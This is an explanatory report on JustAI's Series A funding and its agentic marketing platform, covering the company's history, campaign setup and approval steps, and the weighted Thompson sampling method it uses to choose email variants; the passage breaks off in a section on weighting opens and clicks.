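# JustAI's $17 million Series A and its agentic marketing platform

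## The funding round and the company

JustAI, a San Francisco company that sells marketing software, announced a Series A funding round of about $17 million on 23 June 2026. The company traded as Just Words until October 2025. Businesses use its software to write, test and select the emails, push notifications and in-app messages they send to people who have already signed up. JustAI calls its product an agentic marketing platform, meaning that agents (software built on an AI model that carries out several steps towards a goal) do much of what a marketing team does by hand.

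A Series A is usually a young company's first large funding round after a smaller "seed" round. The company, which already has a product and some customers, sells new shares to venture capital funds. Base10 Partners, a San Francisco fund whose portfolio includes Notion, Figma and Stripe, led JustAI's round. The lead investor normally negotiates the terms and puts in the most money. Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and coaches startups in batches, and Peak XV Partners, a venture firm with roots in India, had backed JustAI earlier and also joined this round.

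JustAI has given two figures for the round. Its press release put the amount at $17 million (JustAI, 2026), while Neha Mittal, the chief executive, wrote $17.5 million in a founder's note on the company's website, under a headline with the $17 million figure. Rounding down would explain the difference, and Entrepreneur India's *Base10 Leads JustAI’s USD 17 Million Series A Funding* (2026) uses the phrase "over $17 million", which fits both figures. Axios also reported $17 million, with Mittal as its source. The difference is small, but every version of the figure comes from the company.

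Individuals also invested alongside the funds. JustAI lists "strategic investors and operators" from Anthropic, the AI developer; Chime, a consumer finance app; and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. It also lists the chief technology officer of HubSpot, a large marketing software company, and the founders of Eppo, which makes tools for running experiments, and Vapi, which makes voice agents. An investment by someone who works at Anthropic doesn't show that Anthropic itself owns a stake or vetted the software. The release doesn't include the investors' names or the amounts they invested. Entrepreneur India described the Anthropic and Chime investors as growth leaders, so they probably have first-hand experience of the problem JustAI works on. Some backers also have ties to JustAI's customers. Notion is a customer, and Mittal wrote that many of her early supporters, including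 several at customer companies, had joined this round as investors and advisers.

JustAI plans to spend the money on engineers, sales and marketing staff, and infrastructure for its agents, and on extending the product "beyond consumer companies" into e-commerce and business-to-business marketing. But the same release describes JustAI as already working with companies in those markets. Presumably it has a few such customers and wants many more. Buyers in either market should ask for a reference from an existing customer in that market.

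JustAI did not disclose its valuation, the price that the round put on the whole business, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the company the new investors bought. For example, $17 million would have bought a tenth of the shares if the company was worth $170 million including the new money, or a quarter if it was worth $68 million. Startups often keep their valuations private, but some disclose them. *Gradial raises $65M for agentic enterprise marketing* (Dina, 2026) reports that Gradial, a Seattle company that also sells marketing agents, raised $65 million the same month at a valuation of $675 million. That was a Series C, two stages later than JustAI's round, so it is not a useful basis for estimating JustAI's valuation. JustAI did announce fivefold growth in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, but gave no dollar figure from which to estimate a valuation.

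### What the software is for: one welcome email

JustAI works in lifecycle marketing, which covers the messages a company sends to people it already knows to get them to start, keep or resume using a product. For example, a language-learning app might send an email with the subject line "Welcome aboard" to everyone who opens an account. The app's staff pay for a sending platform such as Customer.io, Braze or Iterable, which stores the contacts and delivers the email when someone new is added.

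JustAI's software connects to Customer.io. According to Customer.io's guide to the connection, *Just Words*, a marketer builds the campaign in Customer.io and fills in the email with its expected wording before creating templates in Just Words. Customer.io automatically sends data on what recipients do back to Just Words, so the software has results to learn from.

Someone on the app's marketing team suspects that a more concrete subject line, "Your first lesson takes five minutes", would work better. Each version of the message is a variant. The team defines "better" by choosing a conversion, the action it wants from the recipient, such as finishing one lesson within a week. Opens and clicks are easier to collect, but many people may open an email and never take the lesson.

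The usual way to compare two variants is an A/B test. Say that 20,000 people sign up over a month, and software assigns each of them at random to one of two equal groups. The control group gets the original email and the other group gets the new one. Random assignment spreads the keen and the idle evenly across both, so a difference in results too large for chance must come from the email. Suppose that 800 people in the control group finish a lesson, or 8.0%, against 920 in the other group, or 9.2%. Lift is the relative difference between the two rates:

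lift = (9.2% − 8.0%) ÷ 8.0% = 15%

The new subject line converted 120 more people, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. A lift figure needs counts beside it because the percentage alone doesn't show how many people it represents. If 80 people had converted in the control group and 92 in the other, the lift would still have been 15%, but from only twelve extra people. With groups of this size, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur about one time in three even if the two emails worked equally well.

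JustAI sells a platform that runs many variants at once and sends more traffic to the better performers as results arrive. Its Y Combinator page advertises more than 100 variants within a month. In a simple A/B test, by contrast, the traffic split stays fixed until the end, when the team adopts the winner and sets up the next comparison.

### An American company with an Indian investor

JustAI is an American startup, though the Indian business press and deal databases sometimes list it as Indian. *JustAI*, a profile published by its investor Peak XV, describes the company as "Founded in San Francisco". Inc42's *Meet The Startups From Peak XV’s ‘Surge 11’* places its headquarters there, as does JustAI itself. The company's legal name, given in the copyright line of its website, is Choice AI Inc.

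One source of the mistake is Venture Intelligence's *AI based marketing platform Just Words bags $1.7 M*, an Indian deal tracker's entry on the company's 2024 seed round. The entry, which credits the news site YourStory, described the startup as "Gurugram-headquartered"; Gurugram is a city outside Delhi. The tracker's 2026 entry on the Series A, *Peak XV invests in US-based marketing tech co. JustAI’s $17-M Series A*, gives the right country in its headline and the right city in its text.

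The real Indian connection runs through Peak XV. The firm was the India and Southeast Asia arm of Sequoia Capital, the Silicon Valley venture firm, until the two separated in 2023. It already invested outside its home region, and in 2025 it hired a partner from Y Combinator for a new team in San Francisco, according to an article on the website of Peak XV (2025). Its investment in JustAI is older than that team. Peak XV co-led the seed round in 2024, and in September 2025 it took the company into Surge, its programme for early-stage startups, which combines workshops and a community of founders with up to $3 million of seed capital. (That is the programme's ceiling. It is not a figure for what JustAI received.)

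The eleventh Surge cohort began with a gathering in Mumbai on 25 September 2025, according to Peak XV's *Surge 11* (2025). Inc42 counted 12 of the 23 startups as based in India and also listed companies in Sydney, London, Dubai and Singapore. Three, including JustAI, had their headquarters in San Francisco.

JustAI has expressed interest in India twice in two years, but there is little evidence on whether it will expand there. Entrepreneur India reported in June 2026 that the company "intends to expand its engineering talent base and explore market opportunities in India". It is unclear from this sentence whether the engineers would be in India or only the customers. JustAI's American press release, published a day earlier, does not mention India. Singh (2024), in *Just Words raises $1.7 million in seed funding from Peak XV*, reported that the company was focusing on the Indian market, with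 solutions for platforms "like Naukri and Jeevansathi", a job site and a matchmaking site. The report did not call either one a customer. In August 2026 Y Combinator's job board listed several openings at JustAI in San Francisco, at salaries of up to $350,000, though the company may recruit elsewhere by other means.

### From Twitter to JustAI

Mittal traces the idea for the company to her time at Twitter. According to Y Combinator's profile, *JustAI*, she was head of product for retention and growth there and at Pinterest. She earlier worked at Goldman Sachs and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, was the founding engineer of the startup Sensorflow, and co-founded another, CityStructure.

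The founding story is about a single push notification, the alert that Twitter users get when someone else posts, but its details vary between tellings. In the version on Y Combinator's site, Mittal's team changed "Elon tweeted" to "Elon just tweeted" and Twitter gained 800,000 users. The earliest version, JustAI's *Words, words, words* from February 2024, gives the old wording as "In case you missed Elon's Tweet" and reports an immediate uptick on the team's growth dashboards, without giving a number. About two weeks later, Mittal, posting as nehagetschoice (2024), told the story again in *Launch HN* on the technology forum Hacker News. There, the change was from "Jack tweeted" to "Jack just Tweeted", and the gain was 800,000 additional users. AIM Research's *Just Words Raises $1.7M Seed Funding to Disrupt Personalized Messaging with AI* also gives the 800,000 figure, but with Elon's name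 in the notification.

The change of name is trivial if, as seems likely, the name stood for whoever had posted. The difference in the old wording matters more, because dropping "In case you missed" changes the message much more than adding "just" does. The number is also hard to check. AIM Research wrote of 800,000 "new users", while the founders wrote of "additional users" on Hacker News and Y Combinator's site, a phrase that could include lapsed users who came back. None of the four versions gives the period over which Twitter counted them or the result in a control group. The story is a believable anecdote from someone who was there, but it is poor evidence of how much better wording helps and no evidence about JustAI's software, which did not yet exist.

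Mittal and her colleagues' account of the work itself is more solid and explains the product better. All of Twitter's engineering teams shared one content designer. Changing wording took two to three weeks of coordination because staff had to review the new text, translate it into 42 languages and put it into the code, and engineers then had to redeploy the whole application. On Y Combinator's site, Mittal puts the delay at three to six months, but she is counting from the choice of a change to its release. Lessons from past experiments were scattered across documents that somebody had to reread each time. A colleague, Murph Finncum, started an internal tool that let people edit, translate, test and release new wording from a simple screen. Just Words began as an attempt to sell that kind of tool to other companies.

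Mittal incorporated the business on 4 January 2024, according to an anniversary post by JustAI, and took it through Y Combinator's Winter 2024 batch. On 4 March, before Jeff Hara became her co-founder, she and a partner named Kunal used a Hacker News post to open a private test of the product to companies with more than 2,000 monthly users. They offered a 60-day pilot for $2,000, refundable if the customer saw no growth. Customers could use the product on landing pages, paid advertisements, push notifications or email subject lines, a range that went beyond lifecycle marketing.

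The partnership ended midway through the programme. Mittal told AIM Research that Michael Seibel, a partner at Y Combinator, advised her to look forward rather than diagnose the failure. In March she got back in touch with Hara, a Stanford-trained software engineer who had worked at Twitter, Mercari and Automattic, and he became co-founder and chief technology officer. JustAI's blog index, *See what our customers are saying*, dates the announcement, *Welcoming Jeff to the founding team!*, to 1 April 2024. The 2026 press release lists Mittal and Hara as the founders and omits Kunal. Such an omission is ordinary for a startup, but someone checking the company's ownership might ask whether he kept any shares.

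JustAI narrowed its product in the same months. After sitting through a buggy demonstration, a growth manager told the founders that he or she had a different problem. The manager had 20 notifications rotating in one experiment and couldn't tell which worked best. The company rebuilt the software to solve this, letting customers test hundreds of variants in a single experiment and see results for each. It then signed its first paid pilot, followed by its first annual contract. JustAI says it sent more than 10 million emails in 2024 and reached profitability, but it published no accounts to support the claim.

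The seed round brought in $1.7 million. JustAI's blog index dates the news to 1 June 2024, but the press announcement came on 27 August. Peak XV and Y Combinator led the round. JustAI also named two smaller funds, Lobster Capital and Cloud Capital, and a long list of individual investors, with Seibel and his Y Combinator colleague Pete Koomen near the top. The Series A was about ten times the size of all the funding the company had previously announced. The company's headcount by then is hard to establish. Y Combinator's profile still listed a team of four in August 2026, but that figure is probably out of date, since the seed announcement had thanked a founding team of five, apparently without counting Mittal.

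On 23 October 2025, a month after joining Surge, the company changed its name to JustAI. It explained in a post that customers had been asking whether it dealt in "just words", and that it now wanted to sell a complete system, with agents for strategy, writing, choosing messages and measuring results. It kept the old name for the writing component. The post also announced a partnership with Verbose, a lifecycle marketing consultancy, whose strategists would from then on guide how the software was set up and run for every customer.

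## Setting up a campaign and approving its messages

Before the language-learning app can test its welcome email, someone has to connect its sending platform to JustAI. According to JustAI's *Onboarding Guide*, the connection and the account settings take up the first week. A staff member enters the platform's credentials, checks that opens, clicks and conversions are reaching JustAI, and creates an API key, a secret code that the sending platform includes in each request for a message. If the app doesn't yet record the conversion, in this case a finished lesson, its engineers need to fix that first.

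The customer's security team should review the access JustAI requests. On *Braze*, its setup page for the Braze platform, JustAI requests an API key that covers campaigns, templates, segments and the export of user records, and tells the customer to leave the list of permitted IP addresses empty. The key would then work from any computer, so a cautious customer might ask JustAI for fixed addresses to put on the list.

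### Building the welcome email

Next, the marketer creates a template, JustAI's term for the record of one message with its variants, settings and results. JustAI's *Tutorial* on creating a first template also uses a welcome email as its example. The marketer picks the existing email from the sending platform, and the software scans it and fills in what it can. The marketer then describes the campaign and the brand's tone of voice, and chooses a key metric, the result the software will try to improve.

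The template also has four settings that control the writing. Variables are the parts of the email that may change, such as the subject line, the body and the preheader (the preview text beside the subject in an inbox). Fields are blanks for personal details, such as a first name. Attributes, such as subscription tier, divide recipients into segments. Themes, such as "urgency" or "calm", guide the tone.

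The choice of variables should depend on the metric. JustAI's *Core Concepts* pairs the subject line and preheader with open rates, and the button text with click rates. Our app's team wants users to finish lessons, so it would probably let the body and the button vary as well. JustAI's example welcome email uses click rate as its metric, which would not suit this goal.

The team has to choose the attributes before creating the test. According to JustAI's *FAQs*, customers can't edit them afterward and must contact JustAI to add a new one to the account. Each attribute also divides the sends among more combinations. JustAI recommends at least 1,000 sends per variant, or 15,000 for a test of 15 combinations. If the app keeps a tenth of its 20,000 monthly signups as a control group and divides the rest evenly among four variants, each variant gets 4,500 sends a month and passes 1,000 in about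 a week. If the team also wants separate results for three equally large subscription tiers, there are twelve combinations, and each needs about 20 days. Most new users would probably be on the free tier, though, so the paid tiers would take far longer.

A language model can now write the variants. In JustAI's *Tutorial* on generating them, the marketer picks themes and attributes and adds instructions, such as a 40-character limit on subject lines. The drafts appear in a chat window, where the marketer can ask for changes. The marketer can also edit the text by hand. Clicking a green button approves a variant for testing, and the marketer can also approve several at once.

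JustAI suggests that the customer's own staff review the messages before launch. They check that the control copy matches the email now in use, that each piece of text will appear in the right place, and that the wording meets brand guidelines and legal requirements. For translations, JustAI strongly recommends that a native speaker review the text.

The next setting is the control share, the percentage of recipients who get the original email. The default in JustAI's *Configuration* is 10%, with 20% and 50% as common alternatives. At the default, about 2,000 of the app's 20,000 new users would be in the control group. JustAI can either pick a variant at random for every request or keep each person on the same variant, which is the persistent method. It labels the random method "Recommended" but then recommends the persistent one for most uses, as does its onboarding guide. The choice hardly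 matters for a single welcome email. In a series of messages, the random method could give the same person the original copy one day and new copy the next, which would make the two harder to compare.

In Customer.io, the marketer instead adds a random branch to the campaign, with one path as the control, according to the guide *Optimize emails with Just Words*. The team should check that JustAI's own control share is off, because two 10% controls in a row would give 19% of recipients the original email.

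Finally, the marketer changes the template's status from Draft to Active. A template in Draft returns only the control copy, according to JustAI's *Templates*. The marketer still has to launch the email in the sending platform before it goes live. JustAI advises customers to watch for zero traffic or missing events during the first 24 to 48 hours.

### The four agents

JustAI's marketing assigns these steps to four agents, though its help pages organize them by screen. The company's blog article *Beyond Rule-Based Automation* gives the fullest descriptions.

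| Agent | Its job | Its likely part in the welcome email |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Analyses users and past campaigns to work out what to send, to whom and when | Suggests which message or segment to work on; in the documented setup the marketer makes the choice |
| Creative | Writes subject lines, body copy and calls to action | Drafts the variants |
| Decisioning | Picks a variant for each person at the moment of sending | Answers the sending platform's request |
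| Data | Collects opens, clicks and conversions and feeds them back | Credits results to variants and summarises what worked |

Accounts of the agents differ most on how much Strategy decides. In the blog article, Strategy determines what the company should communicate. In the June 2026 press release, JustAI made the more modest claim that Strategy "helps marketers audit users, segments and product surfaces", which fits the setup procedure better. ContentGrip's *JustAI raises $17M Series A for agentic marketing platform* describes Decisioning as working towards goals such as retention or revenue "within guardrails". Braze also lists a fifth agent, Localization, for different languages and cultures.

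In May 2026, the chat assistant could summarise the test open on the screen but could not draw on other tests, although JustAI promised in its FAQs that this was "coming soon". Scattered lessons from past experiments were one of the problems Mittal had described at Twitter, so a buyer may want to ask to see how the product handles them now.

### What happens when the email goes out

Suppose that Ana opens an account on the app's free plan.

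1. The sending platform prepares her email and calls JustAI's interface. In JustAI's *Generate*, the reference page for this call, the request can include the template's ID, Ana's user ID, attributes such as her plan, and a tracking ID for this one email.
2. JustAI rules out variants meant for other segments, picks one of the rest, and returns its wording and ID. If Ana is in the control group, she gets the original wording.
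3. The sending platform puts the wording into the email and delivers it.
4. When Ana opens the email or clicks a link, the sending platform reports it to JustAI, usually by webhook, an automatic message from one system to another. According to JustAI's *Webhooks*, the software matches the event to Ana's variant, using the tracking ID or the platform's own identifiers, and updates its estimates.

According to *What is Just AI?* from Braze, Braze's Connected Content makes the call at send time, and its Currents sends the results back.

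If a call fails, the email should still go out, because JustAI's code for Braze has a space for fallback wording, which Braze uses when the call returns an error. But a call can also succeed without finding a suitable variant. The reply shown for this case on the *Generate* page contains no wording, although according to the FAQs, any segment without an approved variant gets the control message. If Braze treats the empty reply as a success, it could send an email with a blank subject line. The app's team can check by sending itself a test email for a plan that no variant covers.

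The Braze code also goes separately into the subject line, preheader and body. JustAI warns that the three copies must match exactly, because Braze may make separate calls if they differ by even a space. Ana might then get the subject line of one variant with the body of another.

JustAI tracks finished lessons differently from opens and clicks because they happen in the app rather than in the email. JustAI's *Iterable*, the setup page for another sending platform, explains that the company usually credits such an event to an email sent in the previous 24 to 72 hours. The sample code uses 24 hours and credits only the latest email. The app's goal was a lesson within a week, so a lesson on day five would not count. If a second onboarding email went out on day two, a lesson on day three would be credited to that email. The control group loses lessons in the same way, so the comparison isn't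 necessarily unfair, but a short window favours wording that gets people to act quickly. The window is adjustable, and the team should set it to match the goal.

The results can also arrive late. JustAI chooses Ana's variant in real time, but its Braze instructions describe a daily export of results, and its dashboard leaves out the latest three days by default.

Customers who don't want to share personal data can match events to emails in their own database and export the results without names or addresses. They should also check the call at send time, because JustAI's standard code for Iterable passes along the user's ID, or the email address if there is no ID.

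For an audit trail, JustAI can export a record of every call, with the user, the time and the variant. JustAI says people can edit a variant's text without changing its ID, though it generally avoids this after the first send except to fix typos and the like. The ID alone might therefore not prove what a customer read, so a regulated company should ask for the full wording in each record.

### How Auto-Tune writes the next variants

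Auto-Tune is JustAI's feature for replacing weak variants, since a test eventually runs out of promising ones. Some help pages also use the name for shifting traffic between variants. According to JustAI's feature announcement, the software first looks for patterns unusually common among the winning messages, such as their tone, length, keywords or emotional framing. It puts these into a prompt for a language model, together with the brand's voice, compliance rules and the campaign's goal. The model then writes new variants that resemble the winners but differ enough to be worth testing. These join the test, and the process repeats.

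JustAI's *Tutorial* on Auto-Tune shows how marketers review message variants. Auto-Tune normally starts evaluating a variant after 1,000 sends. When there is something to act on, the marketer gets a Slack alert that links to a summary of the test. Weak variants have a red "Archive" button, and new drafts have a green "Approve" button. If the marketer archives the last variant, everyone gets the control message until somebody approves another variant.

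The loop is a reasonable way to come up with ideas, but the patterns are weak evidence about why a message worked. Suppose "Your first lesson takes five minutes" wins. The line is concrete, promises something quick and addresses the reader directly, and we can't tell from the result which of these helped. JustAI's example in *Core Concepts* has the same problem, since its four welcome emails differ in theme, subject line and button text. JustAI also invites customers to ask the chat assistant why a variant underperformed, but a language model can produce a plausible answer whether or not the data supports one. A better test would compare two versions that differ in only one respect.

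### How autonomous the software is

JustAI's marketing describes more autonomy than its instructions do. The blog article defines AI decisioning as choosing the best action for each customer "without human intervention". It adds that Notion tested more than 100 variations without a person having to "brief, build, or approve each variant". In JustAI's job advertisement *Founding Product Lead*, Mittal writes that Pinterest, Notion and Figma use the product to run lifecycle marketing "as an autonomous system". The feature announcement calls Auto-Tune "fully automated". But the May 2026 version of the FAQs stated, "Nothing is ever published without your review and approval."

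Bulk approval is the simplest way to reconcile the Notion claim with this rule. Someone at Notion could have selected 30 drafts and approved them all with one click, without approving each variant individually. Notion may also have had a special arrangement, or the article's claim may be exaggerated. The difference matters to a bank or an insurer, which may have to show that somebody read every message.

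The blog article classifies platforms on which marketers still "approve variants" as decision-support tools rather than true decisioning engines. By that standard, the product described in JustAI's help pages is a decision-support tool for writing messages and a decisioning engine for choosing which message each person gets.

The degree of autonomy depends on the decision:

- **Adding new wording** requires the customer's approval.
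- **Choosing a variant for each person** is automatic, since nobody could review every send.
- **Retiring a weak variant** can be either. The Auto-Tune tutorial promises that "Nothing changes automatically", but the FAQs describe a setting that archives variants automatically, sometimes before they reach 1,000 sends.
- **Declaring a winner** is up to a person. In JustAI's *Milestones & Shipping*, the marketer selects the winning variant and either makes it the control for a new test or sends it to everyone and ends the test.

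The help pages are also inconsistent about how the software divides traffic. A multi-armed bandit (MAB) is a method that sends better-performing variants more often while still trying the others. The FAQs say bandit testing is "not enabled by default" and that customers must ask for it. But *What is MAB and How Does It Work?* calls the bandit the product's "core optimization algorithm", and *Experiments* presents it as the normal method. *Ranking Algorithms* lists one version, weighted Thompson sampling, as "Enabled by default".

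The line in the FAQs is probably out of date, because JustAI's later engineering article, *Tuning Bandits at Fleet Scale* (2026), describes running thousands of bandits at once from a shared set of default settings. A customer can check whether the bandit is on in its own account by looking at the dashboard, which shows each variant's share of traffic over time. With a 10% control group and four variants, an even split gives each variant 22.5%. If the shares stay there long after one variant has started performing much better than the others, the bandit is probably off.

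How messages are approved is less clear. According to the engineering article, customers supply "a few candidate versions" of each message, and a person is involved in the last step when JustAI changes a bandit's settings. These details suggest more human control than the blog article does, but they don't explain what happened at Notion or repeat the promise in the FAQs. A buyer that depends on the approval rule should have it written into the contract, along with who may approve messages and whether automatic archiving is on.

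People at JustAI also do some of the work. According to a job advertisement, a new lifecycle marketing manager at JustAI is expected to take charge of one or two customer accounts within 60 days and "Design and launch lifecycle campaigns or experiments" for them. The FAQs mention weekly meetings with customers and monitoring by JustAI's staff. This may well be good service, but a buyer told that another customer's programme "runs itself" has reason to ask how many hours JustAI's employees spend on it.

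### How long setup takes

The blog article promises integration in "30 minutes to one week". The onboarding guide and the JustAI welcome page for new customers both give two to three weeks, but that includes the time to write and review the variants and start a live experiment. The figures are compatible if "integration" means only the technical connection. The article makes this unclear by also calling the product "deployable" within the shorter time.

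In a testimonial on JustAI's home page, Vera Hui, head of CRM (customer relationship management) at Coursera, says setup took one afternoon and would once have needed a team of developers. Other customers may still need technical help. The Braze instructions involve API credentials, code in each part of the email and a shared storage area for results, and JustAI's welcome page lists connecting the sending platform as a job for developers and data engineers.

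The longer estimate is safer for planning, and results take more time after launch. If the language-learning app went live at the end of week three, its four variants would need about another week to reach 1,000 sends each. With the three-day reporting delay, the first useful results would arrive in week five.

### The full-stack version

By early December 2026, JustAI was advertising a "full-stack" product on its home page that lets customers build, send and measure messages "on JustAI's own delivery". It covers email, push notifications, text messages, in-app messages and landing pages. Previously, JustAI supplied the wording and a separate platform sent the messages. Customers can still connect Braze, Iterable, Customer.io, Salesforce or Klaviyo, but JustAI now also competes with sending platforms.

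The home page describes two optimisers. Content Optimizer chooses which of the customer's written versions of a message to send each person, and JustAI promises that "Your copy stays as you wrote it." Sequence Optimizer changes the order of a series of emails. If the app had a welcome email, a reminder to practise and an offer for the paid plan, the software would choose an order for Ana when she enters the series and learn from the results which order suits people like her. A marketer who approves the three emails should therefore check that each makes sense in any position, because a reminder that begins "As we mentioned on Monday" would confuse someone who got it first.

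JustAI has also named its agent Justine and given it a memory that draws on "every event and attribute" for each send. This seems to address the narrowness of the May 2026 chat assistant, but the home page doesn't specify whether lessons from one campaign carry over to another. JustAI also offers AI-written versions "ready to edit", but the page doesn't state whether they can be sent without anyone editing or approving them.

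Customers can also connect Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini to JustAI and build a series of messages by chatting with one of them. This is convenient for a team that already uses those assistants, but it adds another way into the account. The customer should check whether the assistant can only draft messages or can also approve and launch them.

Moving delivery to JustAI would simplify the data path, since no outside platform would have to request each message and report back. It would also remove an independent record, because a customer that sends through Braze or Iterable can compare JustAI's counts of sends, opens and clicks with that platform's. A customer that gives up its sending platform should arrange to receive the raw delivery records and keep recording purchases or finished lessons in its own systems.

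## How the software chooses a message for each person

When the sending platform requests the wording of Ana's email, JustAI must choose among variants whose true conversion rates are unknown. It can send the one with the best results so far (exploitation, as researchers call it) or try one with little data in case it turns out to be better (exploration). Exploration may lose a conversion each time, but without it JustAI could never discover a better variant.

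Choosing a message for each person is a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, and JustAI's *How the Bandit Works* uses the same comparison. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. Likewise, the software gets data on how a person responds to the variant they received, but not on how they would have responded to the others.

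The usual yardstick for a bandit is regret. JustAI's engineering article defines it as the conversions lost against an imaginary system that always sends the best variant. Over T sends:

regret = (ρ* − ρ₁) + (ρ* − ρ₂) + … + (ρ* − ρ_T)

Here ρ* is the best variant's true conversion rate, and ρ₁ to ρ_T are the true rates of the variants that actually went out.

Suppose the language-learning app sends four variants to 18,000 people in a month. Three convert 8.0% of recipients and the fourth converts 9.2%. With an even split all month, 13,500 people get a variant whose conversion rate is 1.2 percentage points lower than the best one's, so the regret is 162 conversions. The team could instead try each variant on 1,000 people and send the leader to everyone else. If the best variant leads after the trial, the regret is only 36 conversions. But with so few sends, one of the weaker variants will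 lead by chance about one time in three. The remaining 14,000 people would then get that variant, and the regret would rise to 204.

In this example, committing early still beats the even split on average, but a wrong choice means sending a weaker message every month. Always sending the message with the highest rate so far has the same flaw. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), Russo, Van Roy and colleagues simulated three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Sometimes the worst option had two early successes, and the rule then chose only that option because the estimates for the other two stayed at their starting value of 50%.

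### Weighted Thompson sampling

JustAI's default method is a form of Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933 for medical trials, where doctors want to find the better treatment while giving as few patients as possible the worse one. The idea remained obscure throughout the twentieth century and revived only after studies around 2010 showed how well it performed, according to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025). The version JustAI uses for each metric is now the common default on experimentation platforms, according to *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (Kim, 2026), so the method alone is no reason to choose JustAI over a competitor. In *How we made general purpose AI useful for marketing*, JustAI takes credit for the infrastructure around the algorithms, not for the algorithms.

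The method relies on the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is, from 0% to 100%. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape and work roughly like counts of successes and failures. The curve's average is α ÷ (α + β), and it gets narrower as the counts grow. For each email, the software does the following:

1. It looks up a Beta distribution for every variant on every metric, such as opens, clicks, conversions and unsubscribes.
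2. It draws one rate at random from each distribution. Rates near the peak of the curve come up most often.
3. It multiplies each variant's drawn rates by the weights set for the campaign and adds them up: score = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …, where θ is a drawn rate and w is the weight of that metric.
4. It sends the variant with the highest score.

When results arrive, successes increase α and failures increase β. The arithmetic takes little computing power, and JustAI says each decision takes under 100 milliseconds.

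Because the draws are random, the software keeps testing variants it has little data on. Such a variant has a wide distribution, so some of its draws are high enough to win a send even if its average is lower. A variant with plenty of data and poor results has a narrow distribution around a low rate, so it almost never wins. Over many sends, each variant's share of sends roughly matches the probability, given the data, that it is the best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this probability matching.

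Russo and colleagues show the effect with three options. The first two have success rates of about 60% and 40%, each over roughly a thousand trials. The third also has an estimated rate of 40%, but from only a handful of trials. Thompson sampling picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time and the second almost never. It picks the third more often than the second because only the third could plausibly turn out to be the best.

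A fresh draw for each email also helps when results arrive late. With Braze's daily export, for example, the distributions may not change for hours. A method that always picked the highest estimate would send everyone the same variant until the next update, while Thompson sampling keeps sending a mix. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) cites earlier experiments in which Thompson sampling performed better than other methods when feedback was delayed or batched.

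### A new variant against an old one

A variant that has just joined the test has no results, so the software needs a starting estimate, or prior. JustAI starts each variant at μ, the median rate across the variants in the test, and gives that starting point the weight of B imaginary sends. The default for B is 1,000. After n real sends and c conversions, the estimate is:

estimate = (Bμ + c) ÷ (B + n)

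If the median rate is 2%, every variant starts with an assumed 20 conversions in 1,000 sends. A new variant that gets 8 conversions in its first 200 sends has a raw rate of 4%, but its estimate is (20 + 8) ÷ (1,000 + 200), or 2.33%. An older variant with 1,200 conversions in 50,000 sends has a raw rate of 2.40% and an estimate of (20 + 1,200) ÷ (1,000 + 50,000), or 2.39%.

| | New variant | Older variant |
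|---|---|---|
| Conversions and sends | 8 in 200 | 1,200 in 50,000 |
| Raw rate | 4.00% | 2.40% |
| Estimate | 2.33% | 2.39% |
| Beta distribution (α, β) | 28 and 1,172 | 1,220 and 49,780 |
| Range of 95% of draws | 1.6% to 3.3% | 2.3% to 2.5% |
| Share of sends, if these are the only two | about 42% | about 58% |

The new variant's raw rate is far higher, but its estimate is slightly lower because five-sixths of it comes from the prior. This caution is sensible because a variant with a true rate of 2% would get at least 8 conversions in 200 sends about one time in twenty, and a team that launches dozens of variants should expect a few such lucky starts. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, the new variant would win about 94% of the draws based on just eight conversions.

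The new variant still gets 42% of the sends because its distribution is wider. The older variant's draws are nearly always close to 2.4%, while the new one's are often well above or below that. If the new variant's true rate is 4%, it should have about 40 conversions after 1,000 sends. The software would then estimate its rate at 3.0%, and the new variant would win about 95% of the draws. If its true rate is only 2%, it should have about 20 conversions by then, and its share would fall to about 11%. In either case, the software shifts sends toward the better variant, provided that the new one gets enough sends.

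A new variant may not get enough sends if the leader is well ahead. If the older variant had converted 1,500 of its 50,000 recipients (3%), the same new variant would win only about 8% of the draws, despite its higher raw rate. If several new variants split the few remaining sends, it could take months to show that any one of them is better. JustAI has had this problem with an onboarding email, where a mediocre variant received about 82% of all sends for six months.

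Starting from what similar messages have achieved is good practice. Russo and colleagues found in simulations that a flat prior slowed learning and increased regret when realistic rates were low. But their example prior for ad click rates has the weight of about 100 observations, a tenth of JustAI's default. A customer that sends a few hundred emails a month would wait a long time for its own results to outweigh a prior worth 1,000 sends, so it should ask JustAI to lower B.

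It is also unclear how far back the counts go. JustAI's *Metric Configuration* describes a 14-day window for calculating rates and variant performance. If the bandit uses that window too, n and c cover about two weeks, and an old variant's distribution can't keep narrowing forever. But the engineering article describes a leading variant whose distribution kept narrowing as it accumulated data over months, which suggests a longer window.

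Another weakness of the Beta method is that it stores each variant's absolute rate. In Kim's example, two variants convert 10% and 12% of visitors on weekdays. At the weekend more people are only browsing, and the rates drop to 5% and about 6.1%. The second variant is still better, but a variant that got most of its sends at the weekend would look worse than it is. In 86 comparisons from real A/B tests, the level shared by the variants varied about 25 times as much as the difference between them. In simulations with a shifting level, the usual method ended 7 of 20 runs with the best variant on less than half of the traffic, while a method that stored only the differences never did. The practical effect may often be small, though. When Kim simulated both methods on data from 71 real experiments, expected clicks differed by no more than 0.1% in 58 of them.

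JustAI also sends a share of traffic at random, regardless of the draws. It calls this share epsilon and lets customers set it for each template. If epsilon is 20% and there are four variants, each should get at least 5% of the optimised traffic, however poor its results. Thompson sampling already explores by itself, so epsilon adds a second layer of exploration, although JustAI's help pages present it as the control over exploration. Russo and colleagues criticise purely random exploration because it spends as much traffic on options that are almost certainly bad as on uncertain ones. A small epsilon is still useful in case the distributions are wrong, but a large one wastes traffic on weak variants. JustAI's engineers found that epsilon was randomising up to a quarter of all traffic.

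### How opens and clicks can outweigh conversions

The customer wants conversions, but they can be too rare to learn from. JustAI calculates that a variant with one conversion a day would need about 450 days of data before a test could reliably detect a 20% difference. The score can include opens and clicks because they are far more common.

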